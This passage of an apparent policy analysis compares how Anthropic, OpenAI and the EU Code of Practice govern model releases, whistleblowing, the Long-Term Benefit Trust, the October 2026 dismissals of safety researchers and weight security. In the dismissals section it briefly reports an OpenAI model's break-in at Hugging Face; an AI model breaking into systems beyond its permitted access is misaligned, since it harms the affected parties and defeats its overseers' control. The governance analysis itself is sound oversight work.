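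At Anthropic, the release would need the RSO's approval. An officer who agreed with the evaluators could refuse, which under the policy should stop the release. But Anthropic sets out no procedure for a deadlock between the officer and the chief executive, and no rule about who appoints or dismisses the officer, so a chief executive determined to release the model might replace the RSO. If the officer sided with the chief executive, the evaluators could put their objections in the comments that go to the board and the trust with the next Risk Report. The board could then step in, because it has general authority over the chief executive, but the policy doesn't require it to.

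Suppose the chief executive agrees with the evaluators that the model is dangerous, but argues for releasing it because a competitor already sells one that is just as dangerous. Under Anthropic's policy, the board and the trust would both have to approve the release.

This gives an executive who wants to avoid the extra votes a reason to be optimistic about the evidence. One who admits that the risk is high and points to competitors faces two more votes than one who insists that the risk is low. Anthropic partly addresses this by undertaking to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the total. It also shares the full report with at least 200 employees, some of whom would know what the evaluators had said. Until July 2026 the full version went to all staff with regular clearance, who now get one with minimal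 redactions.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend against a model's release, and the chief executive could overrule it. Only the board and its committee could then stop the release. They would have to act within a week, using evidence that the company's staff had prepared and the chief executive had already found unpersuasive.

The Code deals more with the grounds for a decision than with who makes it. Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The European Commission requires that determination to include a safety margin for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and for safeguards that people get around. These are the evaluators' two objections, so a company that ignored them would be breaking the Code, whoever had signed the decision. If it could not show that the risk was acceptable, it would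 have to hold back or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. The measure makes no special provision for arguments about competitors. However, the company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, and no particular person inside it has a veto.

| | Who decides | Who else could stop the release | Who advises or is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, arguing that the risk is low | The chief executive and the RSO | The board, through its general authority | Staff reviewers; the trust |
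| Anthropic, when competitors' risks play a major role | The chief executive and the RSO, then the board and the trust | The board or the trust, by refusing approval | Staff reviewers |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The Safety Advisory Group |
| The Code | Whoever the company's own framework names | Whoever the company gives that power | The monitoring executive; the people responsible for assurance; the EU's AI Office, through a report on the model |

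In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported this from an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Since version 3.1, the policy has included an explicit reminder that the company may pause whenever it thinks it should. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept the disadvantages of stopping, but little evidence about the checks on them, which would matter most if the chief executive wanted to carry on.

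### An officer who also runs research

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Chief Science Officer, became RSO in 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. He took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who remained chief technology officer. Version 3.4 of the policy does not name the officer, so it does not show whether Kaplan still has the job.

The Code's condition is that the executive who monitors risk must not be responsible for research. It is hard to see how a chief science officer could meet it, and a chief technology officer would probably fail as well. This does not put Anthropic in breach of the Code, because the condition only earns a company the presumption. Anthropic could also satisfy it by giving the monitoring to a different executive in the documents it keeps for regulators. Under the voluntary policy, though, the person who approves a model on safety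 grounds has also been a leader of the work that produced it.

There are good arguments for this arrangement. Much of a risk assessment depends on technical questions, such as whether a test revealed everything a model can do, and a scientist who knows how the company trained the model is more likely to spot a bad answer. More importantly, researchers who have spent months on a model may not listen to a risk officer from outside their field, whereas a co-founder who runs research has the authority to tell them to stop. A separate officer can also become isolated and hear about a project only after the company has spent too much on it to turn back.

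The first argument against is that people find it difficult to see the flaws in their own work, even when they are honest and trying hard. A research leader also wants the research to succeed, and in this case the financial interest is very large. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, based on the company's stock-market filing, that each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. That is about 1.4 percent of the company, or around $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens this concern but does not remove it. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the staff who assess risk have incentives that discourage them from taking too much of it.

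Complaints make the problem worse, because an employee who reports that a release broke the policy is in effect challenging a decision that the RSO approved, and perhaps the RSO's reading of the rules. Anthropic's staff can instead report to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO's own conduct must reach a member of the board. But Anthropic does not specify whether approving a release that broke the policy counts as conduct.

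Banking offers some evidence for both sides. The British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards investigated the industry after a series of scandals. In 2013 it found that the three lines of defence had failed partly because banks had let them blur together, which counts against combining the roles as Anthropic has. It also found that the staff who earned the revenue had more status than the people checking them, which counts in favour of giving the job to somebody powerful.

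The Code largely reconciles the two. It assigns ownership of risk to the heads of research and product, for much the same reasons someone might give for choosing Kaplan. A chief scientist who must approve each release and answer for the result would be a very good risk owner. But the arguments about knowledge and authority don't show that the same person should also do the monitoring, interpret the policy or receive complaints. Anthropic could move those duties to another executive of similar rank and keep nearly all the present arrangement's benefits. The main drawback would be slower decisions when the two executives disagreed, but some delay is probably worthwhile when a release is disputed.

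### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

If neither the chief executive nor the RSO is independent of the research, oversight depends more on the bodies above them. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, lists its members in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee looks like the oversight body that the Code describes, although the governance section of Anthropic's policy refers only to the board as a whole.

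The trust stands behind the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that a company files before selling shares to the public, shows how the trust's power to choose directors fits with everyone else's:

| Share class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class T, one share | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; generally no vote on other matters |
| Class F, one share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors |
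| Class A | The public, and the co-founders as ordinary investors | One vote per share, and never more than 49.9 percent in total |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so they would have no direct way to force either faster releases or more caution. The structure protects the trust very well from outside shareholders, but it is less clear how well it protects the trust from the founders.

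On paper, the founders' share does not affect the trust's main power, which is to choose directors, because the share carries no vote on those directors. But this power gives the trustees only indirect influence over a release, on which they ordinarily have no vote. They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and the directors would then have to instruct the chief executive or dismiss him. In the disputed release described above, the model would be on sale long before this process was finished. The trustees' one direct veto covers decisions that rely on competitors' risks. It comes from a voluntary policy, which the board can amend after consulting the trust, without its consent.

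Controlling a majority of seats also does not guarantee a majority of votes. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust were now in the majority. By early October 2026 they no longer were. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the board had seven seats. The trust controlled four of them but had filled only three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted as a bloc against the other three, Amodei's side would have won. The weakness was temporary, because the trust could restore its majority by filling the fourth seat, but it existed a few weeks before the company went public.

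Outsiders have doubted the trust's power for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation, as it stood before the share sale, that would let other shareholders do this without the trust's consent. Any such mechanism would have to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. After the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the essay was correct that the trust can be overruled, but ordinary investors can't do it on their own.

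The employees' part in that combination is important. They might side with the trust in a dispute about safety, since many joined Anthropic because of its stated mission, but they also own shares and have loyalties to the people they work for. OpenAI's board had full legal authority when it dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Anthropic has addressed the risk from investors, but its staff could still follow the founders, and their doing so may now have legal force.

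The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it, Lichtenberg reports, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share is gone. Until then, the founders keep a strong position even in routine governance. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that the company has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

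Anthropic intends the trust to have expertise in AI safety, among other subjects. In October 2026 it had four members and an empty seat. Lichtenberg describes the members as the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The former Fed chair, Ben Bernanke, has run an institution that had to make unpopular decisions. But none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". If evaluators said that a test had understated a model's abilities and the chief scientist disagreed, the trustees would need somebody independent to tell them who was right. Their most useful power in such a case is probably the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

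## Reporting breaches, and protection for those who report them

A company's directors mostly learn about its models from the executives who approved them. If those executives break the safety framework, employees are the most likely to notice, and the board may depend on an employee to report it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published procedures for reporting problems internally. Employees who report a problem outside the company have less to rely on, and their protection depends on whom they tell and where they work.

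### A complaint at Anthropic

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic notices that a large customer has been using a model for two weeks without the classifiers that block exchanges about biological weapons. Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass the classifiers, but the engineer finds no record that anyone vetted this customer. If nobody did, the company has probably broken its commitment to maintain ASL-3 protections.

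In February 2026 Anthropic revised its noncompliance policy, which governs reports of suspected breaches, and it published the new text on 24 March. The revision added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. The informal route is probably the more useful addition. Many suspected breaches will have an ordinary explanation, such as a record kept in another system, and an engineer who is only puzzled may want to ask about it without accusing a colleague.

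If the answer is unsatisfactory, the engineer can file a report, anonymously or by name. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first public version of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, released in December 2025. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool. Anthropic had written the policy for its employees and directors, but it also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models.

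An outside platform keeps the engineer's name off the company's own systems. But if only three people could have seen that customer's settings, a manager can still guess which of them complained, so for specialised work like this, a promise not to retaliate matters more than anonymity.

Under the December 2025 policy, the report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), whom AIWI named as Jared Kaplan. This is awkward in the engineer's case, because the RSO reviews major contracts and may have approved this one. Version 3.4 of the scaling policy lets staff choose among recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO.

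Anthropic then promises to investigate promptly, take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action if it substantiates the report, and document both the report and its findings. Version 3.4 does not specify who investigates, how long they may take, or whether the engineer will hear the result. The duty to document also applies to reports the company rejects, so an executive who dismisses a complaint has to leave a record that someone could later check.

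The board receives quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". Under version 2.2, in force until February 2026, the RSO had to update the board on substantial cases and overall trends, and so could decide which cases were substantial. The newer rule removes that discretion, but a director will not learn much if told only that the company received one unsubstantiated report about customer access.

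If Anthropic substantiates a report and decides that it involves a material safety risk, it has to notify the directors promptly and may also tell the public. If the investigator found that nobody vetted the customer, but that the customer was only developing vaccines, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the breach was real but the risk immaterial. The directors might then not hear about the breach for three months, and they could not disagree with Anthropic's conclusion until they did.

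The officer's quarterly reports originally went to both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 3.4, updates on noncompliance go only to the board. The trustees' regular briefings cover plans and developments related to the Risk Reports, so nobody has to tell them about the engineer's complaint.

As of December 2025, a complaint by the engineer about the RSO's own conduct would have gone to Anthropic's president. Version 3.4 requires at least one recipient to be a board member. That could still be the president, Daniela Amodei, who is a director and the chief executive's sister. But the new wording also lets Anthropic choose a director from outside the company, who would be much better placed to hear the complaint. Version 3.4 has no equivalent rule for a complaint about the chief executive.

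### Breaches that the channel does not cover

AIWI called the policy "partial" because it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles fraud, harassment and other violations of the law under separate policies, which it had not published by December 2025. An employee must therefore identify the kind of wrongdoing they have seen to know which rules protect them. AIWI found the relationship between the policies confusing.

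The narrow scope has mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic turned several of its commitments into recommendations for the industry. Employees have no breach to report if Anthropic falls short of a recommendation, or if they believe a model is too dangerous to release but the chief executive and the RSO followed every step before approving it.

Staff can raise such a worry elsewhere. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, alongside the anonymous channel for breaches of the scaling policy. The forum is a sensible place for a disagreement about risk, but the duties in version 3.4 to investigate, keep a record and update the board apply to reports of noncompliance, so an employee who posts there can't count on them.

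### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is much broader. It covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and concerns ranging from bribery and bullying to unsafe model behaviour. OpenAI first published a three-page version in October 2024, becoming the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The January 2026 version has thirteen pages. Staff can report anonymously through an Integrity Line, which the company has run since April 2024.

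OpenAI sorts reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns, and handles them very differently. A report of misconduct starts an investigation:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case, usually to its compliance, employee relations or security staff.
3. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to decide whether anyone broke a law or policy.
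4. The investigator agrees the outcome, including any discipline, with the appropriate manager.
5. The person who reported gets an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.
6. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, OpenAI may check on that person 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

When someone raises an AI safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team consults experts and tries to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the decision already has "appropriate stakeholder involvement" and take no further action. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

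A lighter process suits many safety concerns. Two competent researchers can disagree about whether a test understated a model's abilities, and an inquiry into who was at fault would make both more guarded. OpenAI also prefers that staff raise these concerns in ordinary meetings first, since the people there know the background.

The problem is that OpenAI's first example of an AI safety concern is noncompliance with its own Preparedness Framework. An intentional violation of its AI safety policies counts as misconduct, but an employee who discovers that the company skipped a required test will seldom know whether anyone meant to. An investigator could establish whether the company ran the test. Under the lighter process, the compliance team might instead find that the right executives knew about the missing test and had decided to go ahead.

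| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of reports | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Misconduct of any kind, and AI safety concerns |
| Recipients | The RSO or another executive; a director if the report concerns the RSO | For safety concerns, the compliance team or the Integrity Line, besides ordinary discussion |
| Response to a breach of the safety framework | An investigation with documented findings | A review, or an investigation if the breach may have been intentional |
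| Timing | "Promptly" | Acknowledgement in two business days and an update within 30 days, for misconduct |
| What the board hears | Quarterly updates on reports, upheld or not | Safety concerns that the compliance team escalates |

OpenAI's policy is the better of the two for most kinds of wrongdoing but the weaker for breaches of the safety framework. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 version, and later judged the revision a large improvement. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revision at least partly addressed eight of thirteen recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the critique arrived.

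AIWI's remaining criticisms are mostly about what happens when OpenAI is unsympathetic. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. OpenAI also has no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders and does not commit to giving the board regular figures.

The promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. American employers usually reserve the right to dismiss staff without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that an internal policy does not normally override this. OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, including isolating someone or singling them out, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That exclusion is reasonable, since reporting a concern should not excuse bad work, but a manager who wanted to punish someone could describe the punishment in the same terms.

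### Unpublished policies and missing figures

In January 2026, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. It had noted in December 2025 that some companies had published fragments. For example, xAI's August 2025 framework mentions protection for employees who alert government agencies to imminent threats to public safety, but doesn't describe a procedure. These companies may well have adequate policies for their own staff, and California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but outsiders can't check unpublished policies for weaknesses.

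When AIWI reviewed the field in December 2025, no AI company regularly published data on how often staff used its reporting channel or what resulted. Anthropic had given METR some information informally during a review. It had also committed to monitor how well it complied with its noncompliance policy. AIWI called this commitment a first among frontier developers, but Anthropic did not describe what it would measure.

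AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation, and how satisfied the reporters were. The number alone would be hard to interpret, because a company with no reports in a year might have had no breaches, or its staff might not have trusted the channel. The anonymous share would help show whether staff trust the channel, because people who trust their employer are more willing to give their names.

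The best figures come from the American financial industry. According to AIWI, about 75 percent of the whistleblowers in successful cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had first reported inside their companies. So had 95 percent of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. The two figures describe different groups, so comparing them gives only a rough guide. If the groups were the same, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of those who went straight to the SEC. A higher rate for internal reporters is plausible, because a company can't punish an employee for a report it doesn't know about.

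American law makes the difference larger, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only internally. AIWI therefore advises employees of AI companies to see an independent lawyer before they escalate anything serious. The safety frameworks direct employees to internal channels, which on this evidence may be riskier for them personally.

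### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that year, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage and said it was removing the more onerous terms, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported the following month.

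The agreements would have undermined even a well-designed reporting channel. Employees who expected to leave eventually, with most of their wealth in OpenAI's shares, had a reason to stay on good terms with the company while they still worked there.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

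- Companies would not use agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
- They would set up an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to other suitable bodies.
- They would support a culture of open criticism.
- They would not retaliate against people who shared information about risks publicly after other processes had failed.

OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and that staff could question the board and leadership at regular sessions, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. That met part of the second principle, but the hotline led to the company's own staff, and the letter had asked for a process that would also reach regulators.

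A month later, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged workers from going to regulators (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). This was a more serious charge than silencing public criticism, because American law already protects people who report securities law violations to the SEC.

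Anthropic's scaling policy now includes a commitment on employee agreements that seems to respond directly to the scandal. The company promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause it does include in an agreement will not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. The right to reveal the clause is important because it lets other people find out if Anthropic breaks its promise.

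The clause does not affect confidentiality agreements. A former employee may call Anthropic reckless, but the clause gives them no right to publish the test result behind that opinion. OpenAI (2026) made the same distinction more explicitly when it published its policy in January 2026. It wrote that revealing trade secrets, unlike raising concerns, remained prohibited except where the law protects the disclosure, and it gave national security as one reason.

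Both companies have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed description of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help the next attacker, and details of a training method could help a rival or a foreign state. But a warning without evidence is easy to dismiss. Platformer wrote that the charges in the 2024 letter felt thin, and suggested that its signatories' agreements might be the reason. The last of the letter's four principles would have done the most to address this problem, but neither company's published text adopts it.

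### Measure 8.3 of the Code

The EU's Code of Practice is sometimes described as requiring whistleblower protection. The actual duty in Measure 8.3 is wider and vaguer. A company that signs has to promote a healthy risk culture, and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. The Code then gives seven examples of indicators of such a culture:

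1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's framework clearly to staff.
2. People can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk, and challenge them.
3. Staff who assess and reduce risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework.
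5. Staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately.
6. The company tells staff about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for example on its website.
7. The company does not retaliate against people who publish information about systemic risks from their work, or give it to the competent authorities, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it.

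Informing staff and not retaliating are therefore only evidence that a company has met its duty. A signatory that forgot the annual reminder would not automatically be in breach, and might cite good survey results instead. One that dismissed an employee for writing to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would find it much harder to argue that its culture was healthy. The AI Office would still have to judge the company as a whole instead of applying a rule to one dismissal.

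The third draft of the Code, published in March 2025, included non-retaliation as a separate commitment. Signatories would have promised not to retaliate against any worker who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or, where appropriate, to national authorities. They would also have promised to tell workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such information.

The final wording is broader in some respects. It refers to any person instead of any worker, mentions publication, and lists forms of retaliation such as demotion, legal action and negative evaluations. But the drafters turned the protection from a promise into an example, and an employee deciding whether to risk reporting a breach would probably prefer the narrower promise.

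One defence of the change is that EU law already forbids retaliation, so a voluntary code need not repeat it. That argument is fair today, but it was weaker in July 2025 because the relevant part of the AI Act did not apply for another year.

The fourth and fifth indicators have no equivalent in the third draft's commitment, and they may be the most useful part of the measure. A company can publish an excellent policy that nobody trusts, and a survey, or a record of reports and the company's responses, would show this. The Code does not require signatories to publish the survey or the record.

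### The EU Whistleblower Directive

Directive 2019/1937 requires EU countries to protect people who learn of breaches of certain EU laws through their work and report them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. It adds no special rules for AI, so a researcher who reports an AI developer has the same protection as an accountant who reports money laundering.

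To qualify for protection, the researcher needs reasonable grounds to believe the information was true at the time and concerned a breach the Directive covers. They can report internally or go straight to a competent authority. A company with at least 50 workers must provide an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The AI Office has had its own anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

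The Directive also deals with the two obstacles that have troubled American employees most. Reporters aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed that they had to disclose the information to reveal the breach. If a reporter shows in court that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted for other, justified reasons.

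An earlier case at OpenAI illustrates the value of that presumption. Sayidali and colleagues, including AIWI's co-leader Karl Koch, describe a senior safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. If a reporter qualified for protection under the Directive, OpenAI would have to prove that its stated reason was the real one.

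The protection covers reports of breaches of law, but not reports that a company broke a purely voluntary promise. The Code narrows this gap for companies that have signed it, because breaking a framework written under the Code may also breach the Act, and an employee needs only reasonable grounds for thinking it does. Protection also depends on location. OpenAI applies the EU terms of its policy in member states where it has 50 or more employees, while a researcher in San Francisco has to rely on American law.

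Going to the press is riskier than going to an authority. In general, the Directive protects public disclosure only if the person has already reported to an authority that failed to act in time, there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, an authority would be unlikely to deal with the problem, or reporting to one would risk retaliation. OpenAI's summary of these rules is looser in one respect. It suggests that an employee may go public without a report to an authority if an internal report led to no appropriate action. An employee who relied on this summary could lose the law's protection, although OpenAI would find it embarrassing to punish someone for following its own policy.

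### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said it had parted ways with the three for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not describe the information or identify the policies.

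Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its model's break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

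Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they described Korbak as METR's technical point of contact in the investigation and denied being the source of a leak to the press. They said they had acted within the working norms of the time. They also told NPR that they feared OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI said it had not abandoned the commitment.

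The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak may have sent METR something that OpenAI considered sensitive while doing work that OpenAI had given him. In that case, it would be true both that he mishandled information, as the company says, and that he was doing his job, as he says. The two sides still dispute whether he had permission, and whether OpenAI would have treated the same conduct as grounds for dismissal if the three had been less outspoken. Neither has published enough to settle these questions. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to withhold details about former staff and confidential material, but its claim that the policies were clear would be easier to believe if it had identified them.

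OpenAI's policy would probably not have protected the researchers. It forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns internally in good faith or report to an outside authority. METR is a private organisation with no legal power over OpenAI, so it is neither an internal channel nor an authority. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The outcome therefore depends on whether the disclosure was authorised, and the policy gives no guidance on that for staff whose work includes talking to an outside evaluator.

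The same difficulty would arise under the European texts. The Directive protects reports to competent authorities, and METR is not one. The researchers' published complaint is mainly about how OpenAI treats safety work and outside collaboration, which would not necessarily breach the AI Act. The seventh indicator in Measure 8.3 was written with authorities and publication in mind. The second indicator, on freedom to challenge decisions, fits the case better but gives a dismissed employee no enforceable right.

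Anthropic's clause on employee agreements would not help one of its own researchers in a similar position either, because OpenAI's complaint was about disclosing information, not about criticism. Anthropic's promise to protect people who report noncompliance might apply if the researcher had also filed a report, but the researcher would still have to show that the report, not the disclosure, was the reason for the dismissal.

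These rules are all written for a whistleblower who steps outside normal work to report a wrong. But safety researchers at AI companies often exchange drafts with outside evaluators, compare methods with people at competing companies and argue with their managers as part of their ordinary work. Much of what outsiders know about the models comes from this. The researchers say OpenAI encouraged it until the dismissals, and they mention a petition about the pace of AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

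Their claim about the effect on former colleagues could be true whoever is right about the dismissals. If the three broke a clear rule, OpenAI could reassure other staff by naming it. But if staff can't tell which rule it was, cautious employees will share less with evaluators, including things they are allowed to share. An anonymous survey of the kind listed in Measure 8.3 could show whether this has happened.

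The Safety and Security Committee is best placed to resolve the dispute, since it can ask the company for information that neither the public nor the researchers can see. It could compare what Korbak sent to METR with the written instructions he had at the time. If there were no such instructions, OpenAI dismissed him under a rule it had not yet written down.

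## Security programmes

A security programme is a company's system for protecting its model weights, and the people, computers and buildings around them, from thieves and saboteurs. The weights of unreleased models are usually the most sensitive information a frontier developer holds.

Security is the clearest example of a duty that concerns both a model and the company. A model's capabilities usually trigger the duty, but the company has to meet it across its whole operation, as with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard.

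In principle, a company could apply extra protection to only its one dangerous model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed this as a stopgap. If Anthropic could not immediately meet a higher security standard, it could store the model's weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. This might work for a model that few people need, but it is much harder for one that the company sells to the public and its researchers use all day.

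### RAND's five levels

Developers often describe their security with a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The scale ranks attackers by their resources. A developer reaches a security level (SL) when it can probably stop attackers of the corresponding rank from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough size of one operation |
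|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their ordinary operations | A hundred professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in their top-priority operations | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

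Security level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand attacks with up to a thousand times the budget of those SL3 covers. RAND judged in 2024 that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would need new research and help from national security agencies to do so.

These levels describe a company's security more than a model's, because attackers can choose the least protected route to the weights. A developer that encrypts its weights but neglects security at its offices is still vulnerable to theft through them.

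RAND's SL3 is easy to confuse with ASL-3, a standard that Anthropic wrote for itself. The two differ mainly in how they treat insiders.

### The ASL-3 security standard

Under version 2.2, a model that needed the ASL-3 security standard had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's list of these attackers included politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets without singling any out.

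The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm these groups could already do. This argument is reasonable for a threshold about helping beginners make weapons, since a state with its own weapons programme does not need that help. But it covers only what the thief would do with the model. A state might steal the weights to catch up in AI, and then lose its copy to somebody less capable.

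To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to do four things:

- It had to work out who might attack, what they would want and how it would revise this analysis over time.
- It had to put controls in place, covering access to sensitive systems, the hardware and software it bought, and monitoring for intruders.
- It had to plan audits, which it expected to include independent checks of its risk assessment and regular tests by well-known outside experts.
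- It had to document how its models would meet the same criteria on a partner's computers.

Only the last of these applies to a model wherever it goes. The second came with an estimate that roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees would have to do security or closely related work, which is 150 to 300 people at a company of 3,000. That number would rise with any hiring, including in sales, even if the company never trained another model.

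The company also has to start before any model triggers the standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic had begun the work when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the standard, because it expected that a model soon would. Recruiting a security team or changing how everyone's computers work takes much longer than testing a model, which a developer can do in weeks. In practice, the company therefore commits most of the spending based on a forecast about future models.

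### Employees who can reach the weights

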